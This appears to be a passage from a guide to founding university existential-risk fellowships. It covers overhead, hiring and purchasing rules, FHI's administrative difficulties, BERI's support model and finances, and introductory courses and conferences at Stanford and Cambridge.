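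Cambridge instead charges overhead as a sum in pounds for each full-time researcher, according to its *Costing and pricing*. More travel wouldn't raise the charge, but another researcher would, so a founder there should ask whether student fellows count as research staff. Few funders pay the whole cost. The university tells its staff that the research councils, which distribute government money, pay 80%, and that charities often pay only the direct costs. Cambridge has to find the rest elsewhere, so a department may be less pleased by a charity's grant than the founder expects.

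Universities can make a fair case for overhead, which helps pay for buildings, electricity, the library, payroll and student counselling. Stanford says its general funds can't cover all of these costs, and the University of California tells its researchers to seek full recovery because its capacity for research suffers otherwise. The argument is weaker for a small fellowship because the rate is an average. Ten students with laptops in one room use far less of a university's facilities and services than a chemistry laboratory does, yet both may pay 54%.

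Full overhead can also bring benefits. Stanford (2026) announced that it will pay 75% of a graduate research assistant's tuition, and charge the grant 25%, if the grant carries the full overhead rate. Anyone who negotiates a lower rate may lose this subsidy, so it is worth checking first.

The published rates are unlikely to fall soon. Federal agencies tried to cap overhead at 15% in 2025, but Congress used its 2026 spending agreement to stop them from changing how negotiated rates work. The AAU, an association of research universities, reproduces the agreement's wording on this. A House committee has approved similar restrictions on three agencies for 2027, according to APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026).

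### Approval to hire

A university normally has to approve a post, its grade and its pay before anyone can offer the job. It does this to treat staff equally, avoid discrimination claims, make sure the money exists and keep donors from choosing the staff. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, had great trouble with this stage. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes senior appointments from outside philosophy as almost impossible, because the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy.

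Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, also writes that the faculty's insistence on conventional academic credentials sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. If so, a requirement meant partly to make hiring fair sometimes made it less fair.

The university had reason to hire carefully, even if slowly, because a bad appointment was hard to undo. Sandberg says that firing people was "basically impossible", so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them.

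Slow hiring can prevent an institute from spending its grants. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, as part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of FHI's money remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and its hiring freeze from 2020.

### A research assistant for a month, at two days' notice

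In sawyer (2022), in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, a post on the EA Forum, one example of a job that universities do badly is hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. Suppose that a Stanford professor needs someone to check a dataset before a deadline. It is Monday, the work should start on Wednesday, and the professor already knows a suitable person who isn't a Stanford student. The university would typically have to do the following:

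1. Confirm that a grant or gift can pay for the work and that its account is open. If Stanford is still classifying the award, the process stops here.
2. Choose a category of employment. At Stanford, someone hired for less than six months or for less than half-time is a "contingent" employee, who doesn't get the regular benefits.
3. Approve the post and the pay, and advertise it if the rules for that kind of job require it.
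4. Check the person's identity and right to work. Federal law gives an American employer three business days after the start date to examine the documents. A British employer has to do its check before the person begins.
5. Put the person on the payroll, arrange for tax and insurance, and provide access to the data.

The legal checks could be done in two days. Most of the delay probably comes from passing the request between the professor, the department, human resources and payroll, who each have other requests to handle. The payroll entry protects the assistant by making the university responsible for withholding tax and for insurance if the assistant has an accident at work, but missing the deadline adds no protection.

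If the month's pay is $5,000, Stanford adds 8.3% for the benefits that contingent staff do get, bringing the cost to $5,415. The total is about $8,339 on a grant with 54% overhead and about $5,848 on a gift with the 8% charge. In this example, the funding source affects the cost far more than the benefits do.

The contractor route is shorter because nobody has to approve a post or add the assistant to a payroll. An outside organization that already holds money for the professor's work, such as BERI, agrees on the task and price with the assistant, signs a contract, collects a tax form and pays an invoice at the end. Two days is realistic with a standard contract and somebody free to sign it. The assistant loses sick pay and most other employment protections, has to handle their own taxes, and would reasonably ask for more than $5,000.

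The law also limits who can be a contractor. In California, a worker generally counts as an employee unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business, although many professions have exemptions. A web developer with several other clients usually qualifies easily as a contractor. A research assistant who works full time under a professor's daily instructions looks much more like an employee, even if an outside organization does the hiring. If the organization misclassifies the assistant, it could owe back taxes and wages. To make the two-day hire legitimate, it might therefore contract for a fixed task, such as checking 2,000 records by a given date, and let the assistant decide how to do it.

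Contractors don't help much if the money still has to pass through the university. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a COVID-19 forecasting project in 2020 and wanted to expand it to warn the whole world about a possible second wave. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Nobody can know how useful the forecasts would have been.

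### Purchasing, and payments abroad

Universities prefer suppliers they have already approved. Checking a new supplier's identity and bank details helps stop fake invoices, and competition between suppliers keeps staff from giving contracts to their friends. Software needs further checks. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that the University of California manages separately from the Berkeley campus, asks staff to buy even an individual subscription to an OpenAI product through its purchasing channels. It asks them not to pay for the subscription themselves and claim the money back, or to start a free trial that turns into a paid subscription.

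The laboratory's reasons are mostly sensible. A new tool may need a review of its security, privacy, licence and accessibility, and the laboratory may already have a licence or be able to get a better price. The privacy check matters a great deal if a fellow wants to put confidential interviews into an AI system, but very little if a program only draws charts from public data. A university could review low-risk tools quickly, or publish a list of tools that fellows can use at once. A founder can avoid most of the delay by asking for the programme's software a couple of months before the fellows arrive.

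International payments involve a second country's laws. To pay a foreign contractor, an American university usually needs a tax form and a record of where the person did the work, and it has to check that sanctions don't forbid the payment. Employing someone who lives abroad is harder, since the university may have to register there as an employer and pay social-security contributions. These rules prevent tax evasion and protect workers, so a university can't waive them for a small programme. But following them is a lot of trouble for one mentor's $500 fee. Some mentors would probably rather work unpaid than fill in the forms, which tends to favour people who can afford to do so.

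### Visas, visiting students and minors

A university that sponsors a visa promises the government that the visitor is genuine and will do what the application describes. It must also keep records and report certain changes. If it does this carelessly, it can lose the right to sponsor anyone, including its professors and thousands of its students. An administrator who hesitates over one unusual summer fellow is therefore protecting the other people the university sponsors. The applicant may also have to wait for a consular appointment or a decision, which the university does not control.

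The programme's own timetable is easier to change than the university's rules. If the programme chooses fellows in May for a June start, foreign applicants may be unable to take part, however quickly the university acts. If it chose fellows several months earlier, it would lose little except some late applicants.

Students from other universities create extra administrative work even if they need no visa. Stanford charges no benefits on the wages of most registered students, but it classes anyone who works for it while unregistered as a contingent employee, including its own students who aren't registered for the summer. It can also pay visiting researchers stipends, which have a separate category in its accounts, but these visitors don't get its subsidy for student health insurance. The programme has to choose between a wage and a stipend, then make sure each visitor has insurance. SERI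 avoids much of this work by taking only continuing Stanford students.

When a programme includes people under 18, the university has to consider supervision, housing, parental consent, staff background checks and how to respond to reports of abuse. Employment law may also limit minors' hours. These are the clearest examples of rules that protect people, and founders should not look for ways around them. ERA requires fellows to be at least 18 on the first day, so the rules for minors don't apply to it. Undergraduate programmes may find it harder to set this requirement because a few students start university at 17.

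### Using the university's name

Universities control the use of their names because applicants and their parents who see "Stanford" on a poster will think that Stanford has some responsibility for what happens to the fellows. A student group can't assume that its members' enrolment gives it permission to use the name. Under California law, nobody may name an organization after the University of California, or imply that the university endorses it, without permission from the university's governing board. BERI's name refers only to the city of Berkeley.

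Funders face limits as well. In its template letter for gifts from companies and foundations, Stanford warns them that restrictions on its name will apply, so a funder should ask before using the university's logo to announce its grant. The delay is usually only the wait for approval of a website or poster, but it can hold up recruitment if the organizers ask in the week that applications open.

### FHI's 308 emails

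One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg says it took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account at the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes per email, that would take about two working days, not counting the wait for replies.

This is an extreme case, reported by an aggrieved party. Sandberg wrote his report just after Oxford closed the institute, and he describes its last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He doesn't give the size of the grant or a breakdown of the emails, so readers can't tell how many came from the faculty's procedures and how many from mistakes or arguments at FHI. The number can't serve as an estimate for a typical university grant.

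The faculty had its own complaints, according to Ough's interviews. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, which must have strained a department with few administrators. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it had considered the best structures for its research, and thanked FHI for its contribution to the field.

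Some of the rules that FHI broke were worth following. A risk assessment helps the university look after a traveller who gets into trouble, and university email keeps research data and records under the university's control. It is harder to see how a few hundred emails could have protected anyone after everyone had approved the grant. A founder in that position could reasonably ask for one named administrator and a complete list of the documents needed, while still filling in the travel forms.

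Good relations with the administrators would make such a request easier. Sandberg admits that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics, and he recommends finding friendly people who can explain each side to the other. FHI instead asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that this was badly received. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still running when FHI closed, so some institutes could operate under the faculty's rules. But FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and did well as an independent organization.

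## How an outside charity does what the university cannot

A research group can avoid many of these delays without leaving its university if an outside charity does some of its hiring and buying. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017 for this purpose. BERI raises money and spends it on what research groups need. Because the money never enters the university's accounts, the university has no award to classify, no overhead to charge and no supplier to approve.

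### BERI's growth since 2017

Critch had a full-time research job and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000 within weeks of incorporating the charity. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) records that the fund granted $14,838, all it had, and that other donors supplied the rest. The fund's manager thought that a body independent of any university could help several groups and act faster than a university could. The manager also knew Critch, which probably mattered a good deal because the charity had almost no record to judge.

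BERI's first jobs were small, and its proposal to Open Philanthropy (BERI, 2017) describes two that it did for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI was arranging its first conference at short notice and outside working hours, when the university's staff couldn't help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer while the centre tried to hire its own through the university. Until then a student, Smitha Milli, had looked after the website. She wrote that the developer usually finished a task the same day and that she could now give more attention to AI safety. BERI chose its testimonials to win a grant, but website updates do seem a poor use of a doctoral student's time.

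Open Philanthropy recommended the $403,890 BERI requested. BERI had budgeted $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI, over a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains that academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help.

BERI also made grants for a few years. According to Timelines Wiki, its first two, in September 2017, were $100,000 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million that December. The following month, BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a venue. BERI had closed the programme by the end of 2022 and passed the remaining money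 to another organization, according to a tax filing reproduced by Intellispect, a site that compiles data on charities.

Those grants complicate any estimate of how much BERI has spent on university groups. In July 2023 BERI counted just over $6 million of administrative and operational support since 2017. Its more recent figure of $33 million covers all programme spending, and presumably includes the old grants, big hosted programmes such as MATS, and more than two further years of growth.

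Sawyer Bernath succeeded Critch as head of BERI in 2020, according to the EA Forum, though a biography on FAR.AI's website, *Sawyer Bernath*, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024. BERI had 14 university collaborations at the start of 2022 and listed 22 research groups later that year. By January 2024 it worked with 37, and BERI (2024) reported that its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two. The second, Elizabeth Cooper, is now executive director. BERI reported 115 active collaborations in April 2026, but these may include sponsored projects that have no university, so the number of university groups has probably not quite tripled since 2024.

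### From a request to a payment

University research groups and individual academics apply to BERI when it announces a round. The 2023 deadline was August 31. BERI accepts successful applicants as "trial collaborators" and doesn't charge them. The number it can accept depends partly on donors. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended a $70,000 grant so that BERI could enlarge its 2024 group.

After that, a collaborator can ask BERI for what it needs. Suppose a professor wants an illustrator to spend 20 hours on a paper before a conference. BERI first checks that the paper is about reducing existential risk and that it has money it may spend on this group. In 2017 Critch also vetted requests for "replaceability", meaning roughly whether the work would get done without BERI. If the university already employed an illustrator who had time for the work, BERI would have little reason to pay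 for another.

BERI then signs a contract with the illustrator, who does the drawings for the professor and invoices BERI. The contract should state who owns the copyright, especially if the professor's university has its own rules on this. BERI's current job advertisement lists intellectual property and contractor agreements among the deputy director's duties.

The most common purchases are ordinary. In its 2023 call, BERI mentioned equipment, software, food and access to an Uber account. With the Uber account, a student doesn't have to pay for a visitor's taxi and wait weeks for the university to reimburse them.

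For longer jobs, BERI's 2017 policy was to try people on small projects, usually for two months, before offering them more work. It expected to try several people for some roles and budgeted for these trials. This would have been useful to FHI, which could hardly dismiss anyone. But the contractor bears more of the risk, because someone who turned down other work for a BERI trial might be unemployed after two months.

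BERI can also supply a regular assistant. In April 2026 it was hiring one for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton, at 10 hours a week and $35 to $50 an hour. The first term was six months, so the total pay would be $9,100 to $13,000. BERI strongly expected to extend the job, provided fundraising succeeded. Princeton could probably have created such a post eventually, and a university post might have been more secure.

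BERI is quick partly because its staff expect small, unpredictable jobs. In an October 2024 BERI recruiting post, Cooper, then deputy director, wrote that she had made 80 entries in her time log over two weeks, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. Over the previous year, she had spent 35% of her time directly helping university groups, 23% on general management and 15% on finance. About half her work was unplanned. A department's purchasing officer may be equally capable but has hundreds of other people's orders to process.

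### What the law requires

BERI is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it has to spend the money on charitable purposes, which include education and scientific research. For example, it could buy a professor a computer for a study of pandemics, but not for a consulting business.

A charity also can't exist to enrich its insiders or other private people. It may pay a contractor a fair price for real work, even if the contractor is a friend of the professor. But if BERI paid that friend $20,000 for a website worth $2,000, the extra $18,000 would be a private benefit, and BERI could face penalties or lose its charitable status.

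The third condition is that BERI controls the money. A donor can restrict a gift to one laboratory, but BERI must keep the power to decide how to spend it within that restriction and to refuse a particular request. Otherwise, a donor could take a tax deduction for $10,000 that BERI had to pass straight to the donor's niece. BERI also needs records that show where the money went.

Researchers may find this condition strange, because a professor who has persuaded a foundation to give BERI $100,000 for her laboratory will naturally think of the money as hers. Legally it belongs to BERI, and she can only recommend how to spend it. BERI presumably approves most sensible requests, but a group that wants an absolute right to its money needs to hold it in its own bank account.

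### Who pays for the free help

BERI's help is free to the group because donors pay for it. The 2024 figure below comes from a tax filing republished by Siviq, and the other figures come from filings compiled by Grantable, a directory of grants and charities.

| Year | Income | Spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 | $2,447,686 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 | $6,024,691 |
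| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 | $6,992,306 |
| 2024 | – | $7,565,461 | – |

BERI's spending tripled in three years. In 2022 the largest item was about $1 million for outside services, which fits a charity that relies on contractors. Salaries and wages for staff other than officers and key employees came to $725,737, and travel to $323,968. In 2024 BERI classed $413,157, or 5.5% of its spending, as management. It spends more than that on administration, because much of its work for collaborators is administrative but counts as programme spending.

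Most of BERI's employees work for the groups and projects it supports. The best-paid in 2023 was a senior policy analyst, Anthony Barrett, who received $191,652. Two machine learning engineers also earned more than Bernath, who ran the charity and received $134,116. BERI argued in 2017 that it could attract engineers because people heading for industry can show employers the working software they build, for which young academics get little credit.

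Donors restrict most of BERI's money to specific purposes. At the end of 2022 it had $5,075,587 in restricted funds and $724,671 that it could use freely. In 2021 Founders Pledge gave it about $1.6 million for six purposes, including work with FHI, CSER and SERI, according to Grantable. Grants for a single group can be small. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Many universities would do about as much paperwork for a grant of that size as for one ten times as large.

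Giving through BERI can also save overhead. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI for the InterACT Laboratory, Anca Dragan's group at UC Berkeley. If the money had gone to Berkeley as a research grant with full overhead on every cost, the laboratory would have had $37,009 to spend. If it had gone as a research gift, the laboratory would have had $53,163 after Berkeley's 10.5% fee. BERI could therefore save more than $22,000 compared with a grant, but only about $6,200 compared with a gift, before counting the cost of its staff. A donor who is happy to make an unrestricted research gift therefore has little reason to use BERI just to save money.

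### Fiscal sponsorship

BERI now offers fiscal sponsorship as well as free collaboration. A sponsored project may need BERI to act as its host, a role the university already fills for a collaborating professor.

Raft Foundation, an American sponsor, supports projects in two ways. A project can legally become part of the sponsor, though its leaders keep a good deal of freedom. This suits a small group that has an idea but does not want to run a payroll. Alternatively, a project can be a separate body that receives grants from the sponsor. This makes it easier for the project to leave, but it has to do more of its own administration and answer for its own mistakes.

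MATS seems to have moved from something like the first arrangement to a charity of its own. BERI's 2023 filing lists the programme's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, as BERI employees, paid $149,845 and $137,700. In 2024 BERI granted $1,521,400 to MATS Research, a charity in Berkeley. The grant probably included money donors had given BERI for MATS. A project that expects to grow should get a promise at the start that it can take its unspent money, name and records to another charity.

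Sponsors usually charge a percentage fee. In its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, BERI mentions sponsorship agreements but no fee. The charity reported $279,826 of income from programme services in 2023 and none in 2022, according to Cause IQ. Some of that income could be sponsorship fees, but it could also be payment for other work.

Other sponsors' fees give a rough idea of the price. The Apereo Foundation, which sponsors open-source software for universities, charges 10% of a project's net revenue, according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Apereo Foundation*. University Impact, a sponsor in Utah, charges 5% on donations to American organizations and 7% on donations to international ones, with a minimum of $5,000 a year, according to the directory's *University Impact*. Rethink Priorities' fees usually start at 14%. On $300,000 a year, these rates come to between $15,000 and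 $42,000. A project with only $20,000 a year would pay University Impact a quarter of its income because of the minimum.

The cheapest sponsor may do much less than others. One that only receives donations and pays invoices can charge 5%, while one that runs hiring rounds in several countries will probably lose money at that rate. A project should compare what each sponsor's fee covers and ask whether it applies to income or spending.

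### Two ways to pay for a student fellowship

In March 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for stipends in SERI's summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy had also supported SERI with $1.5 million that January, but the new money bypassed Stanford. At the 2020 stipend of $7,500, the $210,000 would have paid for 28 students.

SERI could choose the fellows and recommend the payments, while BERI kept legal control of the money and paid the students. Stanford then had no reason to decide whether the stipends were student aid or a training grant. If Stanford had received the $210,000 as a gift and applied its present 8% charge, it would have kept about $15,600, or two stipends. That saving is modest, and BERI's freedom to pay people who weren't registered at Stanford may have been worth more, particularly in 2022, when the fellowship moved to Berkeley and admitted students from elsewhere.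 Open Philanthropy used the same arrangement that year for a $400,000 grant.

In the second route, the funder splits the money between the university and the charity. For XLab's 2025 summer fellowship, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $380,800. Just over a third went to BERI and the rest to the University of Chicago. Open Philanthropy's description doesn't list which of the fellowship's costs each grant covers. It would make sense for Chicago to pay for things that depend on its own systems, such as campus housing, and for BERI to pay outside speakers or buy things at short notice.

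A split grant lets each body do what it is good at, but the organizers have to keep two budgets, make sure nobody charges the same plane ticket to both, and probably write two reports. Fellows should know which body pays them, because they may need a tax form from it the following spring, after the programme's temporary staff have left.

The split also occurs outside fellowships. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 to BERI for work on AI standards and AI risk management, with a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work (Open Philanthropy, 2024). BERI can also give money to a university. Its 2024 filing includes a $250,000 grant to Stanford, which would have had to process that money like any other award.

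### What the collaborators reported

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. BERI deliberately favoured people it had helped recently, and 47 of the 58 had received help in 2021. Twenty-eight people answered. On average, they said that 35% of their projects that BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researcher's time or effort. They said BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

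The 1% comes from a single person, who said that BERI had hindered 20% of their projects. Only 23 people answered that question, and the other 22 said that BERI had hindered none of theirs. The remaining projects, about a tenth of the total, would presumably have gone about as well without BERI.

Respondents mostly praised BERI for being quick and for taking little of their time, which helps explain the good results. One didn't know if they could have set up their organization without BERI. Among the few complaints, one person found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not" and thought they should sometimes have followed their own intuition.

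These answers are encouraging, but the percentages are less exact than they look. BERI gave every respondent equal weight, as it acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose one researcher had help with 20 projects and would have completed all of them anyway, while another had help with one project that depended on BERI. The average of their answers would be 50%, although only one of the 21 projects, or about 5%, depended on BERI. Several people in the same group may also have described the same project.

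Thirty of those asked, more than half, did not reply. The average would fall from 35% to 17% if all 30 had said that none of their projects depended on BERI, and rise to 69% if they had all said that every project did. Both extremes are unlikely, but satisfied collaborators had more reason to reply than people who had used BERI once and forgotten about it.

Respondents also had to imagine what would have happened without BERI. Someone frustrated by a month of dealing with the purchasing department may say that a project would have been impossible, when a colleague would have found other money for it. Respondents also received the help for free and would like it to continue. Anonymity removes their fear of offending BERI, but not their wish to help it impress donors. And the survey didn't measure how valuable the projects were, so a project that happened only because of BERI may not have been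 worth doing.

I would trust the survey's broad result, that BERI usually saved researchers time and seldom got in their way, more than the 35%.

### Oversight and dependence

The most serious objection to BERI is that it lets researchers bypass rules that protect people. A university advertises jobs partly so that someone outside the professor's circle can apply. If BERI hires the person the professor already has in mind, nobody else gets the chance to apply. If BERI buys an AI subscription for a group, the university's privacy staff may never hear of it, even if the group uploads confidential interviews.

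A professor whose research BERI pays for still has the duties of her post. She needs ethical approval for research on people, and she may have to tell her university or a federal funder about staff whom BERI pays to work on her research. A cautious group would tell its department about the arrangement before the first purchase. If the department would object to a purchase, the group should find out why before asking BERI to make it.

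BERI also has its own checks. Its *Transparency* page links to audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy and a code of conduct for employees and contractors. People can also complain anonymously to an outside mediator. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, reports that BERI had an audit committee and no material diversion of assets in 2024. Those ratings are based on BERI's own tax form, and an audit will not show whether a contractor treated a student badly. In 2023, Critch chaired the board and Charles Jess Riedel was its treasurer. Both were unpaid and worked about an hour a week. That is much less supervision than a university provides, though it may be enough for a charity that mostly buys laptops and pays web developers.

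Dependence on BERI is another risk. In early 2024, two full-time people looked after 37 groups. If both had been ill in the same week, many researchers would have had nobody to approve a payment. BERI has since been hiring, and it wants its next deputy director to be able to run the charity within one to two years. It also says the job combines what would be five or six roles at a larger organization, so if this person left, the same problem could recur.

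BERI itself depends on a few sources of money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation supplied about two-thirds of the $19.6 million in grants to BERI that Grantable lists between 2020 and 2024. The foundation manages accounts for donors, who advise it on where to give, so the money may have come from several people. Its share of the recorded grants fell from about 75% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, which is reassuring if the records are complete.

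BERI's free reserves at the end of 2022 would have covered about two and a half months of that year's spending. Restricted money gives a laboratory some protection, since BERI can't lawfully use its grant to rescue another laboratory. But that money doesn't pay for the staff who process the laboratory's invoices.

BERI may even have to return money it has already received. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022, and its bankrupt estate tried to recover some of the gifts. BERI returned all its FTX money in a settlement. The EA Forum lists $100,000 from FTX's Future Fund, which BERI could afford to repay. Repaying a larger gift that it had already spent on contractors might have forced it to cut other work. Universities can face such claims too, but they have far larger reserves.

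Researchers can also lose BERI's help by changing jobs. One survey respondent no longer qualified for support after leaving a research group and had to move their operations to another organization, though they would have liked BERI to help for longer. Fiscal sponsorship might now solve this for someone who starts an independent project, but it could carry a fee, and it would do little for a researcher who moves to a company. A group that relies on a BERI contractor should decide in advance who will pay that person if its professor leaves.

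### When to use BERI, the university or a new charity

BERI only supports groups that work on existential risk. It is most useful to those with a secure university home and frequent small or urgent needs, such as a month of programming, an editor in another country or food for a workshop next week.

The university is usually the better choice for anything that should last several years or depends on official status. A doctoral student needs to be enrolled, and a foreign postdoctoral researcher may need the university to sponsor a visa. Someone who will handle patients' records should work under the university's security and insurance. The two-month trial that makes BERI attractive for a web design job would be a bad way to start an academic career. A group should also ask its own administrators before going to an outside charity, since some departments can buy a laptop in two days.

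A new charity makes sense for a project with several permanent staff and money for at least a couple of years, especially if the project no longer belongs to any one university. The charity will need a board, accounts, insurance and someone who understands employment law. BERI is offering $110,000 to $150,000 for its deputy director. A project paying a 10% sponsorship fee would have to handle $1.1 million a year before the fee reached the bottom of that range.

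Some projects may never need to become charities. Thaddeus Squire, whose organization Social Impact Commons works with fiscal sponsors, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the United States lacks the people and money to build separate administrations for its 1.8 million nonprofits. His work gives him a stake in that view, but a summer fellowship with two organizers has little use for its own annual audit. It could stay with a sponsor for years, as long as the sponsor is responsive and would let it leave.

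## Introducing students to the subject and choosing fellows

A fellowship also needs applicants, but most students have never taken a class on catastrophic risks. Programmes usually introduce the subject through a course, a reading group or a conference before asking students for their own research ideas.

### The Stanford course

Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards expected about 40 first-year students when they first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. Almost 100 came, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). The course covers pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence.

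*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the syllabus for the following year, scheduled 19 lectures over ten weeks, only eight of them on the threats themselves. The rest were mostly about why people find such dangers hard to think about, whether it matters if humanity dies out sooner or later, and what anyone can do. The readings included both science and fiction. For the week on nuclear war, students read a timeline of wars that nearly started by accident, an article on nuclear winter, and a Ray Bradbury story about an automated house that keeps running after its owners have died.

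Luby assigned fiction partly to counter availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Few people can picture a nuclear winter, and he doubted that academic papers alone would help them. The professors also warned against "silver bullet" thinking, the belief that one hero or invention will save everybody. They taught "silver buckshot" instead, the use of many partial measures together.

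Written work counted for 60% of the grade, all of it for one project. Students handed in an annotated bibliography in the third week, then an essay, an outline with a memo on their revisions, and a final paper in June. They also reviewed each other's work. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) reports that Henry Bradley studied a possible nuclear war between India and Pakistan, while Zixian Ma wrote about an AI system with the wrong goals causing extinction. Students who finished the course had therefore done a small version of the work a fellowship requires. The other 40% of the grade was for participation, and students had to take a short quiz after every lecture.

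We have little evidence of what the students learned. One, Rashid Al-Abri, told Stanford News that he now noticed the biases he had studied in class in his social media feeds. Another, Vinjai Vale, said the course had led to his interest in AI. These are good signs, but a university's news office is unlikely to quote a student who found the course boring. Testing students before and after the course would provide better evidence. The test could, for example, ask them to estimate the effects of a nuclear war and say how sure they were.

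The course's effect on what students did next is easier to see. In 2020 SERI had around 20 undergraduate members, some of whom had taken the class. The course also led to Stanford's degree concentration in catastrophic risks, which also covers smaller disasters, such as a large earthquake in the Bay Area. The concentration requires at least 12 courses, and Stanford STS's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* lists "Preventing Human Extinction" among those that count. The course is now COLLEGE 107, and Luby is due to teach it again in spring 2027.

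### Reading groups and the Cambridge course

A reading group is much easier to start than a university course because it needs no professor and gives no grades. Several of these groups have used *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period. Stanford's effective altruism group ran one of these groups online during the pandemic, and more than half the participants came from outside Stanford, according to *Stanford EA has grown during the pandemic*. *The Precipice Reading Group*, which is online and open worldwide, is due to start on December 7, 2026, and last eight weeks.

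The beginners' group that Stanford EA now advertises involves two hours of reading and one hour of discussion a week for seven weeks, or 21 hours in total.

Group size may matter more than the book the group reads. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021) describes a first attempt at an introductory programme on effective altruism, in which 15 to 20 people met for one weekly discussion with free catered food. Only one participant became more involved, mostly because of a friendship with an organizer. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five people per organizer and had the most success with three. Attendance improved, more people did the reading, and each term one to three participants became committed organizers.

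The smaller discussions may not deserve all the credit, because Stanford's group was also growing quickly and changing much else at the time. Jeyapragasan was also counting recruits, which can miss students who learned a great deal about pandemics but didn't want to run a club. One reader worried that a group of three would feel very empty if someone left, though it is hard to skip the reading unnoticed in a group that small.

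In early 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a student group, ran something between a reading group and a course. CERI's *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022) describes eight weekly discussions of an hour and a half, led by a facilitator who didn't need to be an expert. The main reading took nearly two and a half hours in the first week and about an hour in the week on AI, which was the shortest. Participants spent about half the course on particular risks, then moved on to forecasting, rival ways of thinking about the field, and their own careers.

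CERI hoped to reach people who might avoid a course with "effective altruism" in its name, and it said the course had no explicit link to any particular philosophy. A reader objected that almost everything in it came from effective altruists or from longtermists, who hold that our effects on the very distant future matter most. The reader asked whether the course was meant to be even-handed or to recruit people. The organizers admitted that they had worded this poorly. They had wanted to focus on one subject that many effective altruists care about, and had never really tried to make the course independent of the movement.

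They also agreed that the syllabus relied too heavily on Ord and Nick Bostrom. Another critic said that there was better work on climate change than Ord's chapter, and that one week was far too little time to cover climate change, nuclear war and natural risks. The course included a paper criticizing the field's usual approach, but participants read only its introduction in the first week and didn't return to it until the seventh. A founder who borrows this syllabus could put the critics earlier, and should tell students who wrote the syllabus and what movement its writers belong to.

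### SERI's conferences

The first conference of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) required little of students. *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* advertised a free two-day online event in April 2021, with an application that took about five minutes. Successful applicants could also have a free copy of *The Precipice* sent to them. According to Jeyapragasan, more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended.

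Later events were more academic and harder to attend in person. In 2023 more than 40 people presented papers over three days, mainly on how one risk can make another worse. The organizers reviewed each request to attend and kept a waiting list for in-person places, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)'s *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*. Entry was free, but SERI couldn't pay for travel or sponsor visas, so many foreign students could only watch online.

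The April 2026 symposium lasted one day and drew its speakers mainly from the Bay Area. Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had both spoken in 2021, were on the programme. In-person places ran out, but people could still register to watch online. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative scheduled a poster session during the 55-minute lunch break, and a notice for the event invited people to see student research for the first time. The event is much more demanding for a student with a poster than the 2021 one was, because an expert may ask how the method works.

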